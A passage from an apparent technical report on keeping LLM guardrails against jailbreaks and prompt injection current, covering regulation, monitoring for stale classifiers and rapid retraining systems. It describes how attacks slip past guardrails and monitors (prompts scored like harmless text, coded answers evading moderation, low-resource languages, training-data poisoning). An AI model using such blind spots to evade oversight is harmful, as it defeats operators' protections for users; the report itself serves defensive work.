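A guardrail that arrives through a library has to wait twice, once for the library's next release and once for the application's next update. If stage $i$ happens every $I_i$ hours and the schedules are independent, the average delay is

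$$\bar{T} = T_{\text{build}} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_i I_i$$

A library that publishes every 60 days would add another 30 days, or 720 hours, to every total in the table.

Averages also don't show the longest waits, and the applications with those waits are the ones attackers would most like to find. With quarterly updates, one application in ten waits more than 81 days. The calculation leaves out applications with no update schedule, which may wait indefinitely.

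### Who has to update?

Suppliers of free guardrails promise very little. Meta licenses the original Prompt Guard "as is" and makes the licensee solely responsible for deciding whether it is suitable. LLM Guard's MIT licence also comes without a warranty. A developer who builds such a guardrail into an application therefore can't demand a new version from the supplier, and is likely to bear any duty to the application's users.

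The EU's Cyber Resilience Act makes some of this a legal duty. It covers software and devices sold in the EU that connect to a network or another device, and it holds the manufacturer of the finished product responsible for its components. The manufacturer must fix vulnerabilities without delay and provide security updates throughout a support period, normally at least five years. Where applicable, updates must install automatically unless the user opts out. Under the Act as adopted, most duties apply from 11 December 2027, and products sold before then are largely exempt unless the manufacturer substantially changes them. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting.

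The Act mostly doesn't cover free software that nobody supplies commercially. But a company that built LLM Guard into a paid product would have to deal with the library's vulnerabilities itself, now that Protect AI has stopped doing so. The Act also generally doesn't cover a chatbot that exists only as a website, so many applications with guardrails will fall outside it.

For the products it does cover, much depends on whether a bypassed guardrail counts as a vulnerability. Researchers use the word broadly. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) includes any weakness in a system's design, integration or operation that someone can exploit or trigger by accident. Under that definition, a guardrail that misses a known jailbreak would have a vulnerability.

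The Act's definition is also fairly wide, covering a weakness or flaw in a product that a cyber threat can exploit. An injection that gets past a guardrail and makes an email assistant leak private messages seems to fit. A jailbreak that produces an offensive poem is a weaker case, because the user hasn't broken into anything or harmed anyone else's data.

However, counting every bypass as a vulnerability could make it illegal to sell any product with a guardrail. The Act also requires products to reach the market without known exploitable vulnerabilities, and every guardrail misses some known attacks. Security researchers don't usually treat a scanner's failure to recognise a virus as a vulnerability in the scanner.

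On a more workable reading, the vulnerability is in the application that obeys hidden instructions, and the guardrail is one protection against it. The manufacturer would then have to respond to a serious bypass but could choose how, for example by updating the guardrail or removing the assistant's permission to send email. No court appears to have decided the question.

The EU's AI Act describes this kind of attack more directly, but its rules on the subject cover fewer applications because they apply only to high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. Most chatbots are not high-risk systems. Providers of high-risk systems must protect them against attempts to exploit their vulnerabilities, including inputs designed to make a model err. A prompt that fools a guardrail fits that description well. Providers must also monitor their systems after sale and correct those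 that no longer comply, though the Act sets no timetable for updating a classifier.

An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed these duties. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they will apply from 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

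The AI Act could encourage pinning, because a substantial change to a high-risk system can require a new assessment of whether it complies with the law. A provider might leave an old guardrail in place to avoid that assessment. Changes the provider planned for in the original assessment don't count as substantial, so a careful provider would describe routine guardrail updates in it.

Payment-card rules are much more specific. Card companies require businesses that handle card data to follow the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard, under which businesses must keep anti-malware software current through automatic updates. This duty applies whether or not a missed virus counts as a vulnerability. Under a separate rule, businesses have one month to install patches for critical vulnerabilities.

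The anti-malware rule doesn't cover guardrails, because a malicious prompt is text, not software. A shop could comply with the rule by using a virus scanner updated that morning while its chatbot ran an injection detector from April 2024. A business that wants the same assurance for a guardrail has to negotiate it with the supplier, for example by setting a maximum age for the running version in the contract.

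## How can an operator tell that a guardrail has gone stale?

A stale guardrail usually appears to be working. When it misses an attack, it gives the prompt a low score and lets it through, so the log entry looks like one for a harmless prompt. The number of blocks may even fall if attackers have switched to methods the guardrail doesn't recognise, just as it would if they had given up. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, by Jun Wen Leong, gives the example of a classifier whose accuracy drops from 95% to 80%. The drop causes no error message, and an operator who relies on periodic tests may not find out for days or weeks.

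Reading a random sample of allowed prompts would reveal missed attacks, but it takes too long when attacks are rare. In the earlier example, an application receives 100 attacks among 100,000 daily prompts. If the guardrail misses 10 of the attacks and correctly allows about 90,800 harmless prompts, a reviewer has to read about 9,000 allowed prompts, on average, to find one attack.

Automatic monitoring can help an operator narrow down where a guardrail may have gone stale, but it can't replace labels. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) explains that nobody can estimate a model's loss of accuracy from unlabelled data without further assumptions. The problem is worst when the rules change, because the prompts look the same as before and only their correct labels differ. According to *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation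 in Risk Decision Systems* (2026), no monitor that uses only the inputs can detect such a change. In the paper's tests, these changes affected none of the monitoring measures.

Operators also have little official guidance. *Challenges to the monitoring of deployed AI systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) draws on three workshops that NIST held in 2025 and quotes practitioners' repeated calls for such guidance.

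### Watching the scores

The cheapest signal comes from the scores that the guardrail already produces. The operator keeps a reference set of scores from a normal period and compares it with the most recent ones, say the last 100. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic measures how far apart the two sets are:

$$D = \max_x \left| F_{\text{recent}}(x) - F_{\text{reference}}(x) \right|$$

Here $F(x)$ is the share of a set's scores that are at most $x$. An invented example:

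| Scores up to | Reference | Last 100 inputs | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 80% | 65% | 15 points |
| 0.2 | 90% | 70% | 20 points |
| 0.5 | 98% | 85% | 13 points |
| 1.0 | 100% | 100% | 0 points |

If the gap is no larger anywhere else, $D$ is 0.20. The monitor raises an alarm when $D$ exceeds a limit. Leong ran the monitor on 50 streams of harmless prompts, recorded the largest $D$ in each, and set the limit at the 97th percentile of those 50 values.

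Leong then tested four safety classifiers on five kinds of change, including paraphrased harmful prompts and real jailbreaks from public collections. Each stream had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 of the new kind. In 86.8% of 800 tests, the monitor raised its first alarm after the change and raised none on a matching harmless stream. With a window of 100 inputs, the average delay was 39.7 inputs. Every changed stream set off an alarm at some point, so the remaining 13.2% of tests all involved false alarms, either before the change or on the harmless stream.

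These results are weak evidence that the monitor can detect staleness. The streams switched abruptly from harmless prompts to mostly harmful ones, so Leong measured how well the monitor detects a constructed change in scores, not a loss of accuracy. The monitor would also raise an alarm if the guardrail correctly gave every new attack a high score. Attacks are also much rarer in real traffic. In a simulation, new inputs had to make up about 20% of traffic before the monitor detected them at least 80% of the time. For the application with 100,000 prompts a day, that would mean 20,000 attacks a day instead of 100.

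CUSUM, which adds up small deviations over time, needed only 4% in the same simulation but took about 930 inputs. It may not be usable in practice, because its false alarm rate rose to nearly 100% in one of two runs on mixed traffic but hardly changed in the other, and Leong hasn't explained the difference.

Ordinary variety in traffic can also cause false alarms in the KS monitor. When Leong tested it on a mixture of harmless chat, code, creative writing and longer conversations, its false alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Resetting the limit on the mixed traffic lowered the rate to 2.6%. An operator should therefore take the reference scores from the application's own traffic, and probably take them again after launching a feature that attracts different users.

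A more basic weakness is that a prompt that completely fools the guardrail gets the same score as a harmless one, so it barely changes $D$. Leong streamed 22 automated attacks that had fooled one of the classifiers, and that classifier's own monitor missed them in 38 of 40 runs. All the runs reused the same 22 attacks, so they are closer to one observation than to 40. Watching the classifier's confidence might not help either, because Sahoo and colleagues found that confidence can stay high while accuracy collapses when embeddings shift.

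A drift monitor can also stay quiet while a classifier misses more on real text. In *DriftGuard*, Xin, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to recognise toxic comments and tested it on later comments from the same collection. The wording changed too little to set off their drift alarm, and the average score moved by less than 0.001. Yet the share of all comments that were toxic and missed by the classifier rose by 1.2 percentage points. Part of the rise may be due to a higher proportion of toxic comments in the later sample, because the classifier still caught 84.5% of them, close to the 85% that Xin and colleagues had aimed for on the older data. They could count the misses only because the comments already had labels. For live systems, they suggest substitutes for labels, such as delayed reviews and disagreement between models.

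### Comparing two classifiers

An attack that fools one classifier may not fool another, so an operator can run a second classifier on the prompts that the guardrail allowed and have people review the ones it flags. The second classifier can be slow, because nobody is waiting for its result.

Leong tried this with 49 automated attacks that a classifier called DeBERTa had scored as safe. Disagreement with Llama Guard 3 flagged 37 of them, and disagreement with a second classifier of DeBERTa's architecture flagged 46. But Leong had set the limit for disagreement so that 5% of unattacked inputs exceed it. If ordinary traffic behaves the same way, reviewers would have to check about 5,000 of every 100,000 prompts.

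GPT-4o-mini, a general-purpose language model, gave fewer false alarms. Asked to rate the risk of each prompt, it flagged 41 of the 49 attacks and 7 of 1,000 harmless prompts. In Spanish, it flagged only 31 of the 49 attacks. At the prices in the study, checking 100,000 prompts would cost about $3.30 and produce about 700 false flags, so paying people to review those flags would cost far more than running the model.

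It's unclear how well this carries over to ordinary jailbreaks. The 49 attacks came from one automated method aimed at one classifier. Template-style jailbreaks fooled DeBERTa only about 1% of the time, which left hardly any to test the second classifier on. The comparison also works only if the two classifiers miss different attacks, because two that both miss a new attack will agree that it is harmless. They may not differ enough, since guardrail developers use many of the same public datasets. In another of Leong's tests, two models both generally recognised 50 harmful prompts as harmful, so disagreement flagged just one. The guardrail would have blocked most of those prompts anyway, but the number of disagreements is still a poor guide to the number of attacks.

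A second classifier can also break without anyone noticing. Leong tested three reasoning models, which work through a problem in hidden text before they answer. When replies were limited to 16 tokens (word fragments), the hidden reasoning used them all, and no model returned a score for any of 100 prompts. With 500 tokens, almost every reply contained a valid score. If the operator's software treats an empty reply as "safe", a classifier that fails this way will never report an attack. Young found a similar problem in two of ten guardrails, which sometimes answered a harmful request instead of labelling it. Counting invalid outputs would catch both problems with very little work.

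The most useful second classifier for detecting staleness is a newer version of the same guardrail. If the new version catches attacks that the old one lets through, the old one is stale. People still need to read the prompts on which the two versions disagree, because the new version may also block more harmless prompts.

Reviewing disagreements doesn't give a false negative rate, because reviewers never see the attacks that both classifiers missed. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) combines many automatic labels with a few human ones. Suppose a second model marks 0.8% of all allowed prompts as attacks. In a random sample of 1,000, it marks 9, but people find only 3 attacks. The model overcounts by 0.6 percentage points in the sample, so the corrected estimate is 0.2%, though this is very rough because it rests on three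 attacks. The paper's tests used one labelled example for every 15 unlabelled ones, on tasks like image classification and question answering. Missed attacks are so rare that a guardrail operator would need many more labels than that.

### Checking what a prompt does

New jailbreaks can look unlike old ones, but they all have to get harmful answers out of the model. Piet and colleagues built a monitor around this fact, which they call active monitoring. It works in three steps:

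1. A moderation service checks the main model's answer, and the process continues only if the answer is harmful.
2. A language model separates the prompt's exploit from its payload.
3. The monitor combines the exploit with ten known harmful requests, each about a different type of harm, and sends the results to a small language model. If the answers contain at least five types of harm, it labels the prompt a jailbreak.

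The monitor counts types of harm because the small model sometimes ignores the new request and answers the original one. Ten harmful answers produced this way are of the same type, so they count as one.

On the JailbreaksOverTime data, active monitoring caught 95.9% of the jailbreaks that produced harmful answers, at a false positive rate of 1%. It caught 81.5% of all attempts, including those that didn't work. The self-labelling detector did better on this data but much worse on the automated GCG and AutoDAN attacks. Among those that produced harmful answers, the shares caught were:

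| Attack | Active monitoring | Self-labelling detector |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | 79% | 14% |
| AutoDAN | 51% | 10% |

Active monitoring also caught 75% of the jailbreaks that got past the self-labelling detector and drew a harmful answer. Its accuracy stayed constant over the ten months, which makes sense because it doesn't depend on wording.

Its main drawback is that the monitor can't notice anything until the main model gives a harmful answer. Piet and colleagues argue that an effective jailbreak will spread, so a later use will reveal it even if the first doesn't. That's reasonable for exploits that people share, but a jailbreak written for a single request fails the third step because its wording doesn't work with other requests. Answers in riddles or code words could get past the moderation service in the first step. A prompt injection may also produce an ordinary-looking email to the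 wrong person, which no moderation service would flag.

False positives limit its use as well. Some came from harmful requests that the small model answers even without a jailbreak, and others from harmless prompts with words such as "wound". At 1%, an application with 100,000 prompts a day would get about 1,000 false alarms, so Piet and colleagues suggest using the monitor to alert analysts and not to retrain the guardrail automatically. (Sangfor's system, which Ming and colleagues describe, watches live traffic for novelty as part of its update process.)

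### Testing on fresh attacks

To measure how much a guardrail misses, the operator has to test it on labelled attacks, including recent ones. A fixed test set also goes stale, because it contains none of the attacks invented since its release, and once it is public, developers may train on it, deliberately or not. Ming and colleagues note that the usual guardrail benchmarks are largely fixed. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier case of this problem in computer security, where researchers used network-intrusion datasets from the early 1990s for more than a decade, although these had become obsolete within two years.

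*GuardNet* (2026) reports that Protect AI's second injection detector had an F1 of 1 on a test set that overlapped with public data and an F1 of 0 on an unseen one. The paper attributes this to memorisation, but the unseen set, JailbreakBench's behaviours, consists of plain harmful and harmless requests. An injection detector isn't built to flag those, so the zero may reflect the choice of test more than the detector's age. Qwen3Guard's drop in accuracy on the new prompts that Young wrote is better evidence that public scores can mislead. Granite Guardian 3.2 5B lost only 6.5 points on the same prompts, so a fresh test can change which guardrail looks best.

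Abdelnabi and colleagues compare a good security benchmark to a consumer price index, whose basket of goods changes as people buy different things. They write about AI agents that do security work, but their proposal suits guardrails equally well. The tester keeps one stable set of test cases, so that results from different months are comparable, and adds a live set of recent attacks. If the score falls on the live set but holds on the stable set, the guardrail is less effective against new attacks.

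Keeping the live set current doesn't have to take much work. *Jailbreak Distillation* (2025) describes a benchmark that its developers can extend when a new attack appears. They run the attack's published code on a group of models, then repeat an automatic selection of prompts. This covers only attacks published with working code. MLCommons, an industry group that publishes AI benchmarks, also retires old versions. Under the rules in *AILuminate* (2025), anyone who publishes results from a retired version must declare them obsolete for safety decisions.

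The tests need harmless prompts in the same styles as the attacks. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) raises the possibility that developers will increasingly make their systems refuse anything that resembles a known jailbreak. Such a guardrail would score well on a test of attacks alone, as Sangfor's did on role-play, but it would also block many honest users.

Small test sets can show only large changes. If a guardrail catches 90 of 100 fresh attacks, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 83% to 94%, so a fall from 93% to 90% between two months could easily be chance. The operator also learns much less from ten rewordings of one exploit than from ten different exploits.

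User reports and bug bounties can reveal attacks that no public collection contains. Bounties pay outsiders to report successful attacks, which attackers otherwise don't do. Abdelnabi and colleagues cite bounty programmes as a working example of testing against live systems. The number of reports depends on the prize and on how many people take part, so a month with few reports may only mean that few people tried. Recording the number of attempts helps with this. Cunningham and colleagues, for example, counted vulnerabilities per query.

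### What a small team can run

| Signal | What an alarm establishes | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Score monitoring | The scores have changed | Rare attacks, and any that score like harmless prompts |
| Two classifiers | At least one is wrong about a prompt | Attacks that fool both |
| Active monitoring | An exploit draws harmful answers from a model | Prompt injections and single-purpose jailbreaks |
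| Fresh tests | The guardrail misses a measured share of the collected attacks | Attacks that nobody has collected |
| Reports and bounties | A particular attack works | How common the attack is |

A small team should start with the fresh tests, since they are the only signal here that directly measures a false negative rate. Each month, one person could collect 50 to 100 recent attacks from public sources and the application's own incidents, then run them through the guardrail at its production threshold, along with a few hundred harmless prompts from real traffic.

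The team can also afford to run a second model, if privacy rules allow prompts to be sent to it. Running it on only a random sample doesn't work well. In the example with 10 missed attacks a day, a sample of 5,000 prompts would include a missed attack less than half the time. The team would do better to run the second model on every prompt and read only the 50 or so it rates as most dangerous.

Score monitoring takes almost no effort, because standard statistics packages include the KS test. An alarm is a reason to look for a cause, such as a new feature or a broken component, but the absence of one doesn't show that the guardrail still works. Active monitoring is harder to justify for a small team because it requires deliberately generating harmful text, which the terms of a hosted model may forbid.

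A team with time for only one check could look each month for a newer version of its guardrail and run both versions on the same recent attacks, with thresholds set so that both block the same share of harmless prompts. If the newer version catches clearly more attacks, the old one is stale, even if no monitor has raised an alert.

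## How quickly can a guardrail be taught a new attack?

With an automated process, a company can teach a guardrail most new attacks in about a day, once someone has confirmed each attack and collected a few dozen examples of it. The best evidence for this comes from Sangfor and concerns a guardrail it sells. A patch such as a new text rule can take effect sooner, but it usually stops fewer variations of the attack. Documented repairs of real products have taken from one business day to more than eleven weeks.

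### Learning from a single example

Training a classifier usually takes thousands of labelled examples, and an operator who has just discovered a jailbreak may have only one. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, proposed having a language model write the rest. They doubted that developers could build a defence that withstands every jailbreak, since attackers had publicly broken some of the best ones within hours of release. They suggested watching for new jailbreaks instead and quickly blocking each one along with its likely variants. The process has four steps:

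1. A person or a slow classifier finds, after the fact, that a jailbreak drew a harmful answer.
2. A language model summarises how the jailbreak works and writes similar prompts for other harmful requests. Peng and colleagues made 1,000 attempts for each type of jailbreak.
3. The operator fine-tunes the guardrail on these prompts and an equal number of harmless ones.
4. The operator resets the threshold so that the guardrail refuses no more prompts than before.

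Peng and colleagues tested how quickly a guardrail called Llama Guard 2, which screened prompts for three language models, could learn to block six types of jailbreak. They also tested altered versions of each type that the guardrail had not seen, such as one that swapped one cipher for another. Fine-tuning on a single example of each original type reduced the success rate of attacks by 99.6% for the original types and by 93.6% for the altered ones.

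When Peng and colleagues trained the guardrail on the observed examples alone, repeated many times, about 12% of attacks succeeded. Using 1,000 generated prompts for each type reduced that to about 1.3%. Some of the generated prompts were poor. One was supposed to ask for a bomb but asked for a device to warn a community of emergencies. Peng and colleagues don't describe removing such failures, so the guardrail may have learned to treat some harmless requests as attacks.

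They compared fine-tuning with four other ways of using the same prompts:

| Method | What the operator changes | Performance on altered attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | The guardrail's weights | Best of the five |
| Text patterns | A list of patterns that block any matching prompt | Much worse than on the original attacks |
| Embedding classifier | A simple classifier that reads embeddings of prompts | Much worse than on the original attacks |
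| Stored examples | The five most similar known attacks, added to the guardrail's instructions | Held up better than text patterns |
| Defensive reminder | A safety reminder added to the user's prompt | Sometimes better than on the original attacks |

All five methods caused more refusals of harmless prompts from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Fine-tuning caused the smallest increase, but the test probably makes this increase look smaller than it would be elsewhere, because the harmless training prompts also came from WildChat. An application with different users might refuse more harmless prompts.

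The study also measures speed by the number of examples and gives no figure in hours. No one tested new attacks against the updated guardrail and revised them until they worked. Peng and colleagues warn against relying on this approach where one harmful answer could do serious damage, because the process starts only after an attack has succeeded. *Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) notes that Anthropic nevertheless uses the approach as part of its production safeguards.

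### Updating on unfamiliar prompts

With Rapid Response, someone has to find the jailbreak first. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) tried to automate this step in *AdaptiveGuard* by treating unfamiliar prompts as possible new attacks. They worked with Transurban, a toll-road company that runs a customer-service chatbot, and built a guardrail with only 137 million parameters.

The guardrail turns each prompt $x$ into a list of numbers $f(x)$. The system then measures how far that list is from the average for harmless training prompts and from the average for harmful ones, and takes the smaller distance:

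$$d(x) = \min_{c \,\in\, \{\text{harmless},\ \text{harmful}\}} \sqrt{(f(x)-\mu_c)^{\top}\, \Sigma^{-1} (f(x)-\mu_c)}$$

Here $\mu_c$ is the average for class $c$. The matrix $\Sigma$ describes how the numbers usually vary, so a difference counts for more in a direction where training prompts rarely differ. The system flags a prompt as unfamiliar if its distance is larger than that of 99% of the training prompts.

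An unfamiliar prompt triggers a small update with LoRA, a technique that trains a few added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Each update uses one prompt and takes about 0.6 seconds. Across ten types of jailbreak, the guardrail typically reached its best catch rate after two updates, though the slowest type took 38. It learned to catch template jailbreaks faster than requests encoded in base64 or translated into Zulu.

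These speeds are weak evidence of how quickly a live system could be updated, because Yang and colleagues updated the guardrail only on jailbreaks that the detector had correctly flagged. Real traffic also contains unfamiliar but harmless prompts, such as questions about a product launched yesterday. The distance doesn't indicate whether a prompt is harmful, so someone still has to label it, which takes much longer than 0.6 seconds. The detector's reported precision implies that it also flagged about 33 of 954 ordinary prompts. At that rate, an application with 100,000 prompts a day would have about 3,500 to label.

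The detector can also miss harmful requests written in ordinary language. When Ming and colleagues tried AdaptiveGuard on six threats from Sangfor's traffic, it flagged no samples of two of them, both kinds of misinformation, so it never learned them. On the other four, it flagged between 20% and 60% of the samples.

### Sangfor's process, step by step

Ming and colleagues describe a more elaborate system, Self-Evolving Safety Guardrails (SESG), which has been the main way of updating Sangfor's guardrail since April 2026. People confirm each new threat, and software does most of the remaining work.

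Sangfor's security staff learn of new jailbreaks from customers, their own attack exercises, research papers and online forums. Harmful content in ordinary wording is harder to notice, so the system also looks for conversations whose meaning is far from anything in the training data. It gives each conversation $x$ a novelty score:

$$s(x) = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{x' \in \text{NN}_k(x)} \big(1 - \cos(\phi(x), \phi(x'))\big)$$

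Here, $\phi(x)$ is an embedding of the conversation $x$, and $\text{NN}_k(x)$ is the set of the $k = 10$ training examples closest to it. The cosine is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and falls as they diverge. If the average cosine for the ten closest examples is 0.6, the novelty score is 0.4.

The system keeps conversations that score higher than 99% of the training data and groups the similar ones. It alerts staff when a group reaches 30 conversations. Without the grouping, staff would have far too much to read, since about 1% of traffic would pass the cut-off even if nothing had changed. However, an attack seen only a few times never forms a group large enough to trigger an alert.

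Staff decide whether a group is a new kind of harm, a harmless change in traffic, or noise. If it is harmful, they describe the threat, including what doesn't count, and supply at least 30 examples. A description of gambling, for example, covers coaching someone to bet but excludes discussing gambling as a social problem. This takes about two hours.

Three language models then write about 4,000 training samples, half of them harmful and half harmless. For a new form of attack, the system works out how the attack rewrites requests and applies the same changes to plain requests that staff have already labelled. It rewrites harmless requests as well as harmful ones, so the guardrail can learn that an odd style is not itself a sign of harm. For new harmful content, the models write both harmful and harmless requests on the same topic, because otherwise the guardrail could learn to block every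 mention of a topic such as gambling.

A further step checks the labels against the staff's description and sends faulty samples back. The system then runs the current guardrail eight times on each remaining sample. A sample counts as hard if the guardrail is ever wrong about it or if its average confidence is 0.8 or lower. The system keeps every hard sample and some of the easy ones. For each label $y$, harmful or harmless, the number of easy samples it keeps is

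$$\min(\rho_y H_y,\ E_y),$$

where $H_y$ and $E_y$ are the numbers of hard and easy samples with that label. The rate $\rho_y$ is 0.25 for the label that the guardrail handles worse and 0.5 for the other. For gambling, the published totals imply 1,520 hard harmful samples and 560 hard harmless ones. The system therefore added 380 easy harmful samples and 280 easy harmless ones, for a total of 2,740.

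This rebalancing keeps the training data from pushing the guardrail too far toward one label. The original guardrail missed most harmful gambling requests, so most of the hard samples were harmful. Training on those hard samples alone gave an F1 of 90.1 out of 100, and adding the easy ones raised it to 98.6. But using all 4,000 samples gave 97.3, and on role-play attacks the full set did as well as the reduced one. The main benefit of rebalancing is therefore a smaller training set, which saves time in every later round because Sangfor keeps reusing the data.

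Each round of training starts from the original language model and uses all the data kept so far. This takes longer than adjusting the current guardrail, but old threats stay in the training data, and the company can discard a bad version without affecting the next one. The new version's F1 then determines what happens:

| F1 on the new threat | Largest drop on an earlier threat | Next step |
|---|---|---|
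| Below 90 | Any | Generate the training data again |
| 90 to 95 | Any | Extra training |
| 95 or higher | More than 5 points | Extra training |
| 95 or higher | At most 5 points | Deploy |

The extra training uses reinforcement learning and penalises missed attacks more heavily than wrong blocks. If a threat fails twice, the system hands it to staff.

A normal round takes about 16 hours: two for confirmation, five to generate samples, three to check and rebalance them, and six to train on eight high-end graphics processors. Two of the six threats in the study needed extra training, which brought the total to 24 hours. Sangfor's staff used to spend 40 to 90 hours on each threat. These figures exclude the time before someone notices the attack and the time for release review.

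In its first two months, SESG dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. The exception was an attack in a language with little text available for training AI models. SESG failed on it twice because the models that generate the samples are weak in such languages. This gap is worrying because attackers can deliberately choose them.

### How much Sangfor's guardrail improved

The first guardrail in the table below is the one Sangfor put into production in March 2026, and the last is the version after all six rounds. The scores are F1 out of 100.

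| Threat | March 2026 version | After learning this threat | After all six rounds | AdaptiveGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical Chinese rewriting | 72.7 | 96.7 | 96.2 | 93.6 |
| Territorial misinformation | 21.6 | 99.0 | 99.1 | 18.8 |
| Dangerous safety advice | 61.0 | 99.2 | 99.2 | 70.1 |
| Gambling | 52.4 | 98.6 | 98.2 | 86.4 |
| Role-play | 84.1 | 98.4 | 97.9 | 94.5 |
| Mathematical disguise | 58.0 | 97.0 | 97.0 | 92.5 |

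The guardrail also blocked fewer harmless requests. For gambling, the share of harmful requests caught rose from 42.6% to 98.9%, and the share of harmless requests blocked fell from 17.8% to 1.5%. For role-play, the share of harmless prompts blocked fell from 66.9% to 1.7%.

Several of the paper's authors work for Sangfor, whose staff helped build these tests from the company's own traffic. The starting scores are low partly because the tests include prompts that the original guardrail got wrong. The later scores may be high partly because the training data and the tests both follow Sangfor's view of what is harmful. This matters most for subjects such as territorial claims, where people in another country might label the same sentence differently.

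Three further tests use published attack methods instead of Sangfor's traffic. They contain only harmful prompts, so precision is always 100%, and F1 can be converted into the share of attacks caught:

$$\text{TPR} = \frac{F_1}{2 - F_1}$$

F1 here ranges from 0 to 1. By this formula, the guardrail's catch rate rose from 60% to 89% for classical Chinese, from 70% to 94% for role-play and from 56% to 86% for mathematical disguises. The guardrail had not trained on any of these test prompts, so some of what it learned applies beyond Sangfor's traffic.

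But Qwen3Guard, which was released in 2025 and had no such updates, did about as well on two of the three tests. Its smallest version caught 96% of the role-play attacks, and its largest caught 84% of the mathematical ones. It could therefore already catch some of the attacks that SESG taught Sangfor's guardrail to catch. The results on classical Chinese attacks are better evidence for the value of updating, because the best guardrail without updates caught only 66% of them.

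Ming and colleagues also repeated the six rounds with three other base models, the largest with 8 billion parameters, and saw similar improvements. The method doesn't seem to depend on a particular model, though other companies have not yet reported results with it.

### Changes that need no retraining

An operator can often block an attack before a retrained guardrail is ready. The simplest way is to add a text rule, such as a pattern that matches the jailbreak's distinctive wording. In Peng and colleagues' study, such patterns cut the success rate of the original attacks by more than a factor of 15 after one example of each type, but did much worse once the attacks changed. Rules are therefore a useful stopgap, mainly against people who copy a jailbreak from a website without editing it.

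Stored examples are somewhat more flexible. The guardrail looks up known attacks similar to the current prompt and uses them to make its decision, so an operator can teach it a new attack by adding an entry to a database. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) describes a system that searches for newly published jailbreak datasets on a schedule, such as weekly or monthly, and adds their contents automatically. With weekly searches, the system finds a dataset three and a half days after publication on average. That is longer than a round of retraining at Sangfor, and an attack may have been in use for some time before anyone publishes it in a dataset. Ming and colleagues also argue that stored attacks are a weak defence against new variants.

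A third option is a guardrail that reads a written policy each time it checks a prompt. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two downloadable models of this kind, with 20 billion and 120 billion parameters. A developer gives the model a policy and a piece of text, and the model works out whether the text breaks the policy. A traditional classifier is not given the policy and has to infer it from thousands of labelled examples. The developer of a policy-reading guardrail can change the rules just by editing the policy.

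OpenAI uses a similar internal tool, Safety Reasoner, and says it can change a policy in production faster than it could retrain a classifier. The company often launches a product with strict rules and adjusts those rules as it learns more about the risks.

Accuracy is still a problem. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports that the larger model was right 46.3% of the time on a test that gave it several policies at once, compared with 52.2% for Safety Reasoner. These scores understate accuracy on individual policies, because an answer counted only if the model judged every policy correctly. With five policies and independent errors, a model that was 86% accurate on each would score about 47%. But OpenAI says that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still do better.

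Policy-reading guardrails also take a lot of computing power to run. In some of OpenAI's recent launches, safety reasoning accounted for as much as 16% of the total computing power. To reduce this, the company uses small classifiers to choose which content the larger model checks. This can bring back the original problem, because the larger model may never check a new attack that the small classifier misses.

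Written policies seem best suited to new rules and new kinds of harmful content. A bank could add a sentence about gambling to its policy and test it the same day. A new way of disguising harmful requests is harder to handle by editing the policy, because the guardrail has to identify the request before it can apply any policy. Retraining on examples of the disguise is likely to help more.

### What fast learning can damage

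An update can make a guardrail worse at things it used to do well. Yang and colleagues tested for this by measuring F1 on 954 ordinary prompts after teaching the guardrail each new attack. F1 averaged 85.2% with LoRA and 80.0% when they updated all the weights.

The 80.0% may hide a complete failure. Of the 954 prompts, 640 were harmful, so a guardrail that blocked everything would have a precision of about 0.671 and catch every harmful prompt. If F1 treats harmful prompts as the positive class, its score would be

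$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.671 \times 1}{0.671 + 1} \approx 0.803.$$

The updates contained only attacks, so the guardrail may have learned to block nearly everything. That would also explain why it caught 100% of the examples of each new attack. The LoRA version probably avoided this, since its F1 stayed within 0.4 points across the updates.

Sangfor's retraining on all its saved data seems to prevent forgetting. F1 on the classical Chinese attacks was 96.7 after the first round and 96.2 after five more. The average on six general benchmarks rose slightly, from 85.3 to 86.8. The training set grows with every round, though, so retraining will become slower and more expensive.

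Overblocking is a greater concern for Sangfor. Its deployment rule depends only on F1 on the new and earlier threats, and sets no limit on wrong blocks in ordinary traffic. The final rates of wrong blocks, 1.5% for gambling and 1.7% for role-play, come from tests with many difficult harmless prompts, so they should be lower in normal use. But Anthropic aims to refuse only about 0.1% of ordinary conversations, and an F1 score can't show whether Sangfor's guardrail comes close to that.

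Attackers can also try to corrupt the training data. Huang and colleagues found that poisoning 1% of it could make a guardrail block up to 100% of a chosen kind of harmless input or miss up to 96% of attacks. This damage may barely change the overall error rate, so operators should test different subjects and formats separately. They should also read the generated samples, because a person who confirms the original jailbreak may miss a problem that appears only in its variants.

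Ming and colleagues cite the risk of poisoning as a reason to keep human confirmation in SESG. Two hours of staff time seems little to spend on this protection, even if it is incomplete. Systems that update without human checks, such as *GuardrailAgent*, are more exposed to poisoning. Even without an attacker, a guardrail that retrains on its own labels can reinforce its mistakes.

### How long real repairs have taken

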